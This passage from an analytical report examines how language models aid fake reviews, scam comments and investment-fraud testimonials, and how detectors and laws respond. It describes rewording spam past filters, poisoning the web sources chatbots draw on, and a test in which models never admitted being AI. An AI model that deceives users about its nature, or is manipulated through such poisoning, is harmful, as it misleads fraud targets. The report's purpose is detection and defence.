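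Amazon can check who bought a product, but shoppers mostly have to judge a review by its text. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 British adults to decide whether each of 50 reviews of home and kitchen products was real or AI-generated. Half the reviews came from Amazon, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half, with instructions to imitate ordinary customers. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

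Participants judged 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the generated ones to be real. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, but confident participants were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who knew language models well.

The more stars a review gave, the more likely participants were to call it fake. Their accuracy therefore rose with the star rating for generated reviews (correlation 0.75) and fell with it for real ones (−0.72). Meng and colleagues call this a scepticism bias towards praise. It might protect some people from investment testimonials, which are mostly enthusiastic, but a fraudster can easily add some hesitation. In one of OpenAI's cases, scammers staged a group chat and wrote in doubts from less confident investors.

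Seven leading language models of early 2025 judged the same reviews, and none got more than half right. They recognised only 9% of the generated reviews, compared with 36% for the human participants. Grok-3 called every review real, and o1 recognised about 1% of the reviews it had written itself. The models tended to judge long reviews as real. These models are now old and had only the review text and product details, so the result is weak evidence of what a platform can detect in 2026 using its account and purchase records.

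In this experiment, "real" reviews were written by people but were not necessarily honest. A five-star review from one of the Facebook groups would have counted as real. Meng and colleagues cite 2023 British government research which found that at least one in ten reviews on such shopping sites was probably fake. At that rate, two or three of the 25 "real" reviews would be fake. The participants also saw each review alone, whereas a shopper can compare it with others on the page. All the generated reviews came from one model with careful instructions, so fakes made with less care may be easier to spot.

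Experiments with other kinds of text gave similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of such tests, includes one on restaurant reviews. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviewers who suspect that a book is machine-written, summarises several more.

| What people judged | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews (Meng and colleagues) | 288 | 50.8% |
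| Restaurant reviews | 151 | 53.2% |
| Texts in which people present themselves | 4,600, in six experiments | 50–52% |
| Poems | not given | 46.6% |
| Text by GPT-3, after training in detection | not given | about 55% |

The result for self-presentations matters most for investment fraud, because a fake testimonial has to describe the invented investor's life as well as the profit. People who use language models for writing every day are a clear exception to the pattern. They recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that gave it away. Meng and colleagues found no such advantage for people who said they knew the technology well, perhaps because knowing a tool is different from writing with it daily. Length may also matter, since the real reviews in their test averaged 36 words and the generated ones 66, which gives even an expert little text to judge.

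### Copied comments on YouTube

A comment under a video needs an account but no purchase, so it is far cheaper to fake than an Amazon review. *Evolving Bots* (Na, Cho and Shin, 2023) measured how scammers used such comments in August 2022, based on 22.5 million comments on 45,322 videos by popular YouTube creators with American audiences.

The bot accounts they found copied or slightly reworded YouTube comments that viewers already liked, so the text suited the video. The comments advertised nothing, and the bots put the link to a scam site on their profile pages instead. The original comments had 707 likes on average and the copies 27, but YouTube displayed the copy above the original in about a fifth of cases. More than half of the bots got at least one comment into the first 20 that a viewer sees.

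Similar comments also helped researchers find scam bots on YouTube. Na and colleagues trained a language model on YouTube comments and used it to group comments with nearly the same meaning under each video. They then visited only the profiles of commenters in these groups, 2.46% of all commenters, and checked the links there against databases of known scams. They found 1,134 bots, which promoted 72 scam campaigns and had commented on 32% of the videos.

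Most of the campaigns advertised fake dating services or vouchers for video games, and none of the main categories was investment fraud. The study is therefore evidence about how comment bots work, not about how many people they draw into fake investments. Its method could only find bots that copied comments, so it would have missed any that wrote original ones in 2022 and cannot show how common copying was.

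Na and colleagues expected bots to start using language models, which could write a new comment for each video from its captions and existing comments. Grouping similar comments, which cut the number of profiles the researchers had to visit from 12.5 million to about 308,000, would then find fewer bots. The rest of their method would still work, because a scam needs a link or a contact somewhere. YouTube can check all its users' profiles without visiting them, so unique wording probably hinders outside researchers more than YouTube itself.

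A language model would not save the scammers money here, since copying is free. It would help only if it kept accounts open for longer. Na and colleagues tracked the bots for six months, during which YouTube closed 48% of them. Some of the closures may have had nothing to do with repeated text, and the remaining accounts did well enough with copied comments. The gain from unique wording depends on how strictly a platform acts against copying, and YouTube does not seem to have been very strict in 2022.

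Some newer detectors assume that bot comments are bland. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) describes one for meme coins, cryptocurrencies that start as a joke and are worth only what the next buyer will pay. It uses a language model to label short slogans without context as bot comments and personal comments that give reasons as human. This should catch crude hype, but it would also flag real buyers who write excited slogans, and it would miss praise that a language model has tailored to a particular coin and discussion.

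*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that their members used language models and image generators mostly for get-rich-quick schemes, low-level fraud and "passive income" projects, much more than for hacking. Many of these schemes earn so little per post that they needed automation well before ChatGPT, and their operators used the new tools to make up for low returns by producing more. This suggests more fake reviews and testimonials, but it is weak evidence of more profit, since many similar offers can push returns down further.

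Some members of these communities also try to influence chatbots' answers by filling the web with pages that the chatbots may use as sources. One forum user claimed to own more than 30% of the sources that a chatbot used for a niche topic, though this had not yet brought any extra visitors. This claim is weak evidence that the method works, but if it does, someone who asks a chatbot whether a broker is honest might get an answer based partly on praise the broker invented.

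### False investors

Li, Rahmati and Nikiforakis (2024), in *Like, Comment, Get Scammed*, come closest to measuring investment testimonials. From October 2022 to March 2023 they checked 20 YouTube channels every hour and saved the comments, including many that were later deleted. They classified 206,306 of the 8.8 million comments, from 10,541 accounts, as scams. In a random sample of 300 of these, two were harmless.

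Ten of the channels were about money, and they received 72% of the scam comments. Two cooking channels got nearly as many per channel, so the scammers were not targeting only people interested in investing. Some comments were little more than a phone number, while others told a short story about a fictitious adviser and the large profits the writer claimed to have made.

The scammers also staged conversations between several of their own accounts. A few accounts claimed to have done well from investing, others asked them to recommend an adviser, and another gave the adviser's contact details. Li and colleagues found 2,957 of these conversations, which made up 5% of the scam comments. They recognised the conversations mainly because the replies came within 15 seconds of each other.

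Li and colleagues also looked for disguised phone numbers and for profile pictures copied from the channel's owner. These methods don't depend on scammers reusing sentences, so unique wording should weaken them much less than it weakens the method of Na and colleagues. However, Li and colleagues say that AI-written scripts might escape their filters.

The contact details are harder to vary than the praise. The researchers extracted 2,814 phone numbers and 272 Telegram usernames from the comments and profiles, and in the largest campaign 112 accounts advertised the same number. A language model could write a different success story for each of that campaign's 4,045 comments, but they would all have to send readers to the same number. YouTube could remove the whole campaign at once by blocking that number, but it closed only 31% of the scam accounts over the six months. About 60% of the comments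 disappeared, most of them within a day, but viewers who had received one as a reply kept the notification.

Li and colleagues then posed as inexperienced viewers and contacted 74 of the scammers. Fifty replied and asked for payment, 38 of them for a cryptocurrency investment. They promised returns of between 15% and 1,300% a week. Half of the scammers typically answered within a minute, and one did not notice when the researchers addressed him by the wrong name. The median conversation had only 22 messages from the scammer, so these scams took far less work than romance-baiting.

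One scammer invited the researchers to a Telegram group where more than 150 accounts, all controlled by the scammers, were posting invented profits. The group also appeared to include real victims. Language models would make such accounts cheap to run. If 150 accounts each wrote ten messages a day, the total would be 1,500, the same as in the earlier estimate for a month of chat. At list price, those messages would cost about $15 a day with GPT-6 Sol and 77 cents with GPT-6 Luna.

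But pasting a prepared script into one group after another costs nothing. A language model improves on the script only if newcomers ask questions, because the fake investors can then answer in the newcomer's language and stay consistent with what they said last week. That might make a hesitant person pay, but a scripted group may already be convincing enough. Li and colleagues observed one group from the outside and could not compare scripted groups with model-run ones.

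The cryptocurrency wallets of 31 scammers had received between $1.1 million and $2 million, depending on the exchange rate used. Half of the people who sent Bitcoin paid $305 or less, and one paid $226,486. Li and colleagues estimate from this that all 10,541 accounts may have taken more than $100 million. They count each account as a separate scammer, although many advertised the same phone number. Scaling by the 3,086 phone numbers and usernames instead gives roughly $45 million to $85 million. Both estimates assume the wallets received money only from comment scams.

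### Generated endorsements on video

Fraudsters promoted fake investments on video before AI could generate the footage. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which presents a collection of scam videos for testing detectors, includes promotions for BitConnect, which offered daily income on deposits, and BitClub, which linked a $500 purchase of Bitcoin mining capacity to daily earnings. Both schemes collapsed before 2020, so their promoters had to praise them personally or find others who would.

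A deepfake can show a trusted person endorsing a scheme they would never have agreed to endorse. The case for uplift is therefore stronger for video than for written praise. Any scammer can invent a satisfied customer without AI, but it is hard to fake a video of a famous fund manager recommending a particular WhatsApp group by name.

Fraudsters had substitutes for deepfakes. Li and colleagues describe an older scheme in which scammers played past interviews with celebrities as fake live broadcasts on YouTube and offered to double any cryptocurrency that viewers sent in. The uplift from a deepfake is whatever it adds to a scheme like this. The SEC's complaint about the seven companies that ran WhatsApp investment clubs is good evidence that fraudsters pay to advertise with deepfakes of financial professionals. However, it contains no comparison with advertisements that used an ordinary photograph,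 and the companies may have used deepfakes because they were cheap rather than because they worked better.

### From phone chargers to fake brokers

People's inability to recognise generated text by reading it is the finding most likely to hold for investment fraud. Experiments with reviews, poems and self-descriptions gave similar results, and an investment testimonial is not obviously harder to write. People may read more carefully when their savings are at stake, but the participants in these experiments were already looking for fakes, and few fraud victims are.

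The effect on sales is harder to apply to investment fraud. Some of it came from Amazon's search results, where products moved up after their sellers bought reviews and stayed higher for at least two months after the campaign ended. Praise in a private group chat doesn't affect a search ranking. Buying a $25 humidifier is also a very different decision from transferring $25,000, so nobody can estimate the number of fraud victims from four extra sales a week.

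Fake praise for an investment, however, may work for longer. Disappointed Amazon customers had pushed ratings below their original level within weeks of the campaign's end. Victims of investment fraud usually notice the fraud much later, and scammers who run a group can delete complaints posted there.

Because Amazon labels verified purchases, a seller has to spend about $19 on a convincing review of a $25 product. A fake broker can post any number of testimonials on its own website for free, and needs accounts only to spread them elsewhere. Language models therefore remove a larger share of the cost in investment fraud than in fake Amazon reviews, mainly where someone posing as a fellow investor has to answer a victim individually.

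### The law on fake reviews

In the United States, an FTC rule on reviews and testimonials has been in force since 21 October 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, it bans these practices, among others:

- fake reviews, and reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience
- reviews by a company's insiders or their relatives that do not mention the connection
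- rewards that depend on a review being positive or negative
- the suppression of negative reviews

The rule also forbids buying or selling fake signs of popularity, such as followers or views from bots. It covers any review with an invented customer or experience, including those generated by AI. The Facebook trade would have broken the rule because sellers refunded only people who left five-star reviews.

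The rule lets the FTC go straight to federal court and seek a penalty of more than $53,000 for each violation (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026). If a court imposed the maximum for every fake review, the penalty for each would be about 2,700 times the $19.37 that it cost the seller in the example, so a one-in-2,700 chance of paying would double the expected cost of a review. Cheaper text would not change that calculation, but the penalty deters sellers only if they believe they might have to pay it.

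The FTC has used the rule sparingly. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) reports that the letters drew on consumer complaints and information from the companies, which had five days to respond. The FTC had not decided that any of them had broken the rule. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's overview from August 2026, still presents these letters as the main sign that enforcement is increasing.

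By the end of 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in only one lawsuit, according to DLA Piper (2025). The suit, against Growth Cave, was mainly over false claims about how much customers could earn, but the FTC also objected to some of the company's testimonials. The case is closer to investment fraud than a typical fake product review is, because the company used the testimonials to sell the prospect of an income.

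In the same month, the FTC decided that the AI writing service Rytr was not responsible for fake reviews, although the company had earlier settled with the agency. So in the United States the legal risk falls mainly on those who buy, sell or post fake reviews, and much less on the makers of tools that can write them.

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has made it illegal since April 2025 to write or commission fake reviews. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer and competition regulator, can impose fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025 Google and Amazon both gave the regulator formal undertakings to do more against fake reviews. Meng and colleagues cite a government estimate that misleading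 endorsements and hidden fees cost British consumers £2.2 billion a year, but the estimate does not give a separate figure for fake reviews.

Neither law is likely to deter the people who run scam compounds, who already risk long prison sentences for fraud and trafficking. The American rule can be enforced against the businesses that supply them with fake followers, if those businesses have an address and a bank account within a court's reach. The British duty has an advantage here because a review site can remove praise for a fake broker wherever the broker's owners live. But neither law gives anyone a practical way to check a private Telegram group where scammers control the chat and most of its members.

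## Detecting and counting machine-written fraud

Platforms use detectors, programs that pick out suspicious texts or accounts, to find and remove fake investors and scam chats. Researchers use them to count machine-written fraud and measure how fast it is growing. Every detector makes mistakes. A platform's staff can check doubtful cases by hand, but a researcher with a million texts has to estimate how many were wrongly flagged.

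### Text, behaviour and infrastructure

Text is the easiest thing to examine. A detector can look for sentences that many accounts repeat, words common in spam, or statistical patterns that language models leave in their writing. It can also examine an account's behavior and connections, such as when it posts, how quickly it answers and which accounts it follows. Many accounts in a campaign may also share payment addresses, web domains, phone numbers or devices.

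Language models change the text of fraud most, which weakens methods that look for repetition, such as Na and colleagues' grouping of similar YouTube comments. Models partly change how accounts behave, because an account can now hold a sensible conversation at any hour. But somebody still has to create the accounts and make them support each other, and that leaves traces. The infrastructure hardly changes, because a fake broker with model-written web pages still needs somewhere for victims to send money.

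### The fox8 botnet

In 2023 the operators of a network of bots, accounts that pose as people but are run wholly or partly by software, accidentally exposed it when the bots posted ChatGPT's refusals on Twitter (now X). ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a standard sentence calling itself an AI language model. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

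The phrase alone was a poor detector. Of 100 accounts Yang and Menczer checked by hand, 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, one of which had a name similar to fox8.com, a real news outlet. The researchers searched for those links and found 1,140 accounts, which they called the fox8 botnet.

Most of the accounts promoted cryptocurrency. They used selfies stolen from other sites, and each followed about 13 others in the network, a number that varied much less than it does among real users. Any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged replies as two other accounts that had posted the phrase. The three websites were registered within two days of each other and shared an IP address. The investigation started from the slip in the text and identified the network through shared links,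 connections and infrastructure.

The detectors of the time did badly:

- **Botometer**, a tool that scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, rated nearly all the bots as human. Its makers had trained it before ChatGPT came out.
- **GPTZero**, a commercial text detector, put the probability of machine writing near zero, even for the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself.
- **OpenAI's own text classifier**, which the company later withdrew, gave the bots slightly higher average scores than people (57.7 against 48.6 out of 100).

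Yang and Menczer chose as their cut-off the score that best separated the 1,140 bots from 1,140 human accounts. It gave an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bots caught, and 1 is perfect). The same cut-off flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41%. When they examined the 250 highest scorers by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Some people scored highly because they had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

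The fox8 bots are a sample of careless operators, since careful ones don't post refusals. About 81% of the refusals came from requests for harmful content and 4% from other forbidden requests, such as financial advice. Yang and Menczer warn against generalizing from these shares, because answers to innocent requests don't reveal that a model wrote them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The classifier failed on random accounts partly because half of the accounts in the first test were bots, while bots of this kind were rare on Twitter. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 1% of them are bots. A detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of honest accounts will flag 9,000 bots and 19,800 honest users, so more than two thirds of its flags will be wrong. The table shows how the result depends on the false positive rate.

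| False positive rate | Bots flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

Researchers often compare text detectors at a false positive rate of 5%, as *Who Writes What* (2025) does, following an established benchmark. That is a fair way to rank detectors, but a platform that used the same threshold to close accounts would ban more than five honest users for every bot.

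A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the platform runs another such detector, with the same error rates, on the 28,800 flagged accounts, it again flags 8,100 bots but only 396 honest users, so 95% of the remaining flags are right. Two text detectors rarely make unrelated mistakes, because both may misjudge the same short or formal writing. The mistakes of a text detector and a list of known scam wallets are much closer to unrelated.

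User reports are another source of evidence. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian et al., 2026) analyses an experiment in which people spent five days on a test platform with 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to spread political opinions without getting suspended. Combining users' reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than either alone. However, more than a quarter of the platform's accounts were bots, and participants knew to look for them and could earn a bonus for finding them. Targets of investment fraud lack these advantages. In earlier studies, more than half of the accounts that people reported as bots were typically human.

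### Text detectors in 2025 and 2026

Text detectors have improved greatly since fox8, at least on long passages. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial products on passages of about 500 words. The 495 human passages all predated ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, either from a plain request or in the style of a particular author.

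| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Style-imitating AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

GPTZero could not recognise the fox8 tweets in 2023, but three years later it caught nearly all plain AI text. A result of zero false positives in 495 passages is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which could mean almost 6,000 wrongly flagged accounts on the imaginary platform. Fraudsters also have more reason than most people to make a model imitate somebody, and Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing or editing by hand.

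Free tools vary much more. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a BFI brief on research by the economists Jabarian and Imas, reports that Pangram made almost no errors, while open-source detectors mistook up to 78% of human texts for AI. Error rates can depend heavily on the threshold, the score above which a text counts as machine-written. In *Who Writes What*, the detector GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. Another detector, Binoculars, flagged hardly any at either setting. A "detected" label therefore means little without the false positive rate at the threshold used.

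The results are worse for social media posts, which are much shorter than 500 words. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. The models read a user's earlier messages and wrote a reply at the point in a discussion where that person had replied. The texts averaged around 140 characters.

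The researchers measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written post higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5. Five existing methods, including Binoculars, scored between 0.60 and 0.70. Models that the researchers trained on their own data reached 0.96 to 0.97.

That success carried over only partly to the fox8 accounts, whose posts came from an older model and a different platform. On these, the newly trained detectors scored about 0.72 and the existing ones between 0.54 and 0.62. Some of the drop may come from the data, because Yang and Menczer could not be sure that ChatGPT wrote every fox8 tweet. But *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) reports a similar drop for a detector trained on generated reviews of businesses on Google. The detector's F1 score was 99.98% on similar reviews but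 lower on an outside collection of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. Platforms can retrain their detectors as new models appear, though fraudsters can switch to another model within hours.

Rewording can also get spam past filters that look for typical spam rather than machine writing. Researchers had a language model rewrite spam emails, and SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, classified up to 73.7% of them as legitimate, compared with at most 0.4% when a program replaced words from a dictionary. The rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email. Spam filters also check the sender's address and links, so this result measures only how well they catch spam by its wording.

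### Honest people use language models too

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor detector of fraud, because honest people also use language models to write. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped to write about 18% of the text in consumers' complaints about financial companies. Treating machine-written text as a sign of fraud would therefore flag some of the people who report fraud. The share was just under 10% in small firms' job postings, which task scammers imitate.

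If 18% of honest users on the imaginary platform wrote with a language model, and all the bots did, a flawless detector of AI text would flag 10,000 bots and 178,200 honest users, so only about 5% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. People who write in a second language would suffer most. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reported that some of them use AI to get their wording right. Amazon and Trustpilot said they would allow customers to post AI-assisted reviews. Sherry He, one of the researchers who studied the Facebook market for Amazon reviews, advised platforms to look at how bad actors behave instead of discouraging honest customers from using AI.

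A fake broker's website is no easier to recognise by its prose. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 27.5% on sites that few others link to. A newly invented broker's site would belong to this second group, along with those of legitimate small businesses such as dog walkers and roofing contractors.

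### From flagged texts to a true share

Counting is easier than accusing, because a researcher doesn't need to know which flags are wrong, only how many. Let p be the true share of machine-written texts, T the share of them that the detector catches (its true positive rate), and F its false positive rate. The detector flags p·T of all texts correctly and (1 − p)·F wrongly. Solving for p gives

true share = (flagged share − F) / (T − F)

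Suppose a detector flags 3% of reviews and catches 90% of machine-written ones. If its false positive rate is 1%, the true share is (3 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 2.2%. If its false positive rate is 3%, the true share is zero, because the detector would flag 3% of reviews even if people had written them all. A small error in the false positive rate can therefore reduce a small estimate to zero. If the estimate is negative, the false positive rate used was too high or the result is due to chance, and the detector has found no sign of machine writing.

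Researchers can measure F by running the detector on texts from before ChatGPT, almost all of which people must have written. Visokay and colleagues did this for 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. In the years before language models spread, the share of pages their detector flagged was well above their corrected estimate. They also allowed the error rates to differ by language, length and type of site, and to change after 2022, since people's writing changes too. They excluded the commercial version of their main detector because its mistakes were too similar to the free version's for it to serve as an independent check.

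The estimate also depends on T, the share of AI texts that the detector catches. Binoculars caught only 15% in a test on languages other than English, so Visokay and colleagues did not use it for pages in those languages. If T is 15% and the detector flags 3% of texts, the true share of AI texts is 14% when F, the false-positive rate, is 1%, but 8% when F is 2%. This makes it hard to count machine-written fraud in Arabic, Portuguese or Italian, languages in which scam workers use ChatGPT to write.

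### How much spam do machines write?

The best-known estimate of machine-written spam comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda studied hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had identified as malicious or unwanted between February 2022 and April 2025. They used emails from before ChatGPT to measure false positives. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 language models had written 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise emails, which are targeted messages that ask, for example, a company's finance chief to transfer money.

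The spam figure would change little even if the detector were fairly inaccurate. If 51% is the flagged share and the detector catches 90% of machine-written emails (T), the true share is 56% with a false positive rate of 1% and 54% with a rate of 5%. The figure for business email compromise is more sensitive, falling from 15% to 11% over the same range. The researchers call both figures conservative because they used the most precise of their three detectors, and precise detectors tend to miss more machine-written text.

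The choice of emails affects the estimate more than the detector does. The sample contains only messages that Barracuda recognised. If rewriting by a language model helps spam get past filters, the most successful machine-written spam is missing and the true share is higher. On the other hand, the estimate counts emails rather than spammers, so somebody who sends a thousand reworded versions of one message counts a thousand times. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

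Barracuda found that the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than those people wrote, but were no more urgent. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to improve their emails rather than to change their strategies. Some emails were reworded versions of others, which Barracuda compares to the tests that marketers run to find the most effective wording. But spammers would also reword emails if they only wanted to avoid filters that look for copies, and the reported findings don't show that they tracked which version worked better.

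The study is good evidence that spammers have adopted language models, but weak evidence of uplift, because it has no data on how many recipients replied or paid. Mass spammers adopted the models faster than people who write to one finance chief at a time. If the main attraction were better persuasion, those targeted writers should have adopted them at least as quickly, so the main gain may be in producing many clean, varied texts.

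### How many reviews do machines write?

Meng and colleagues found that people can barely tell generated reviews from real ones, so estimates of how many reviews are generated depend on detection software. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports that Pangram's detector flagged 909 of 30,000 reviews of 500 bestselling products. Lambert's *Over 96% of eBay & Lazada Reviews were Human-Written in 2024* reports that Originality.ai's detector flagged 2.65% of eBay reviews and 3.72% of reviews on Lazada, a Southeast Asian shopping platform. Both writers work for the company whose detector they used.

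The table applies the formula to these figures and to the spam study, assuming that each detector catches 90% of machine-written texts.

| Texts | Flagged | True share if F = 1% | True share if F = 3% | True share if F = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 51% | 56% | 55% | 54% |
| Business email compromise | 14% | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Lazada reviews | 3.72% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Amazon front-page reviews | 3% | 2.2% | 0 | 0 |
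| eBay reviews | 2.65% | 1.9% | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for reviews depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, which Spero does not give. Epoch AI found no false positives for Pangram, but it tested passages of 500 words. The real Amazon reviews in the test by Meng and colleagues averaged 36 words. Among the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others. This is somewhat reassuring, because the two groups would have had similar ratings if the detector had flagged reviews at random. But the detector could still be more likely to wrongly flag smooth, enthusiastic writing.

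Spero also reports that 93% of the flagged reviews carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label. That fits the Facebook trade, in which reviewers bought the product, but it also fits honest customers who asked ChatGPT to tidy up their wording, and the detector cannot distinguish between the two.

Lambert says the eBay and Lazada figures are in line with the false positive rates of the company's detectors, which are under 1% for one version and under 3% for another. The older reviews allow a better check. Between 2018 and 2021, when hardly anyone could have used a language model to write a review, the detector flagged 0.5% to 1.1% of eBay reviews each year. If the average of 0.9% is the false positive rate, the true share in 2024 was about 2.0%. The same calculation for Lazada gives 3.3%. If the detector's error rate stayed the same, these estimates are more believable than zero or the raw figures.

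The data do not justify Lambert's statement that AI reviews on eBay rose by 420% between 2018 and 2024. The share of reviews flagged as AI-written rose from 0.51% to 2.65%, but almost all of those flagged in 2018 were false positives, so the percentage compares real AI reviews with errors. The data may not come from product reviews either, because Lambert describes the reviews as "on the eBay mobile app", which could mean reviews of the app itself.

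Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, used a method that does not judge the text. They took 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of businesses from 2023 and 2024, and compared those posted shortly before and after each date on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. Trustpilot marks reviews as verified when it can link them to a real transaction. The study used these as a comparison group because a fraudster can post an unverified review much more easily.

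In the week after a new model's release, the average rating of unverified Trustpilot reviews fell compared with that of verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star reviews. Price cuts did not have this effect, which makes sense if text was already so cheap that its price no longer limited anyone. Lerman and colleagues think companies most likely used AI to attack competitors, though they note that Trustpilot may simply be better at removing fake praise. Honest customers with a complaint may also find it easier to write one when a better model comes out, which would affect unverified reviews in the same way.

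The method measures only the short-term response to each event, so Lerman and colleagues say they cannot estimate what share of reviews machines write. It also provides little evidence about investment fraud, where scammers mostly need praise for themselves.

### Filters that judge one message at a time

Romance-baiting chats are harder to detect than spam or fake reviews, because most of the messages are friendly and contain nothing false that a stranger could check. Gressel and colleagues tested whether tools AI companies offer software developers would detect them. They could not ethically send victims' real chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations based on a scam manual. Each covered seven days of the hook and line stages, with 30 to 50 messages a day. They also had it write 250 tax scams, 250 online shopping scams and 250 ordinary chats.

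The researchers ran every message through Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They counted a conversation as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

| Type of conversation (250 each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
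| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The romance-baiting figures overstate how well the tools worked. When the researchers read the flagged conversations, they found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's tool, for example, had classified an affectionate joke about the target's awkwardness as harassment. None of the tools detected the scam in any of the 250 conversations.

The 18.8% probably reflects the length of the chats. A seven-day conversation contains 210 to 350 messages, so a tool that wrongly flagged one message in 1,300 would flag about a fifth of the conversations. A platform using such a rule on real users would flag couples and close friends who message each other all day.

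The test gives developers good reason not to rely on these tools to stop scams, but it is weak evidence that romance-baiting is undetectable, because Gressel and colleagues did not test a system designed to recognise it. OpenAI's tool and Perspective are meant to detect harassment, hate and similar content, and they also missed the tax scams, which use threats and urgency. Llama Guard, which has categories that cover crime, caught most of the cruder frauds.

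GPT-4.1 wrote the synthetic conversations and checked that they contained the right tactics, and three human experts then reviewed 40% of them. A model that follows a manual may produce every tactic in order, which would make the chats easier to recognise than real ones. Real chats also contain photographs, links, several languages and weeks of dull small talk. Some of these features could make detection harder, but others, such as a link to a fake exchange, would make it easier. Experts can confirm that a generated chat is believable, but not that 250 of them are as varied as real chats.

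### Judging the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues propose that detectors look at how a conversation develops, for example whether intimacy grows quickly and the talk then turns to money. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case that shows why this could work, a 28-day exchange between a scammer and Chatterbox, software that plays a potential victim.

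The scammer first complimented the invented man's posts on the social network Truth Social and asked about his age and job. After five days and only a dozen messages, the scammer suggested moving to WhatsApp or Telegram. On WhatsApp, the scammer sent daily greetings, photographs and messages about meals and exercise, then a link to a magazine about Bitcoin and an offer to teach him to invest. On day 12, the scammer pressed him to install a trading app. Almost any of these messages could come from a friend, but their order shows that this is a scam.

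Few companies can see that order. Truth Social had only the first five days of the conversation. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, can't read them. OpenAI or Anthropic would see, at most, the drafts that an operator pasted into a chatbot. The target's phone holds the entire conversation, and Spokoyny and colleagues suggest using transcripts like this one to train a program that runs on the phone and recognises scammers' behaviour.

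The base-rate problem applies to such warnings too. Suppose a phone checks 1,000 new contacts, two of whom are scammers. If it catches both and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, its owner will see about 20 false warnings and two correct ones, and may learn to ignore them. But a false warning harms an honest friend much less than a closed account does, so the program can tolerate more mistakes than a platform can. It could also wait until the stranger brings up an investment. In the Chatterbox example, this happened at the earliest about a week before the request to install the app, which would have left time to warn the target before any money moved. Spokoyny and colleagues have not tested warnings of this kind, so their work does not show how many people would heed them.

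Gressel and colleagues also suggest that users set a suspicious contact a task that people do better than language models, such as certain kinds of counting. Asking directly did not work in their 2025 tests. They asked three leading models whether they were AIs, using five versions of the question 20 times each, and none ever answered that it was. However, tasks that only people can solve become outdated as models improve. A human operator who uses ChatGPT for translation would also pass such a test, which would wrongly reassure the target.

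### Decoy victims

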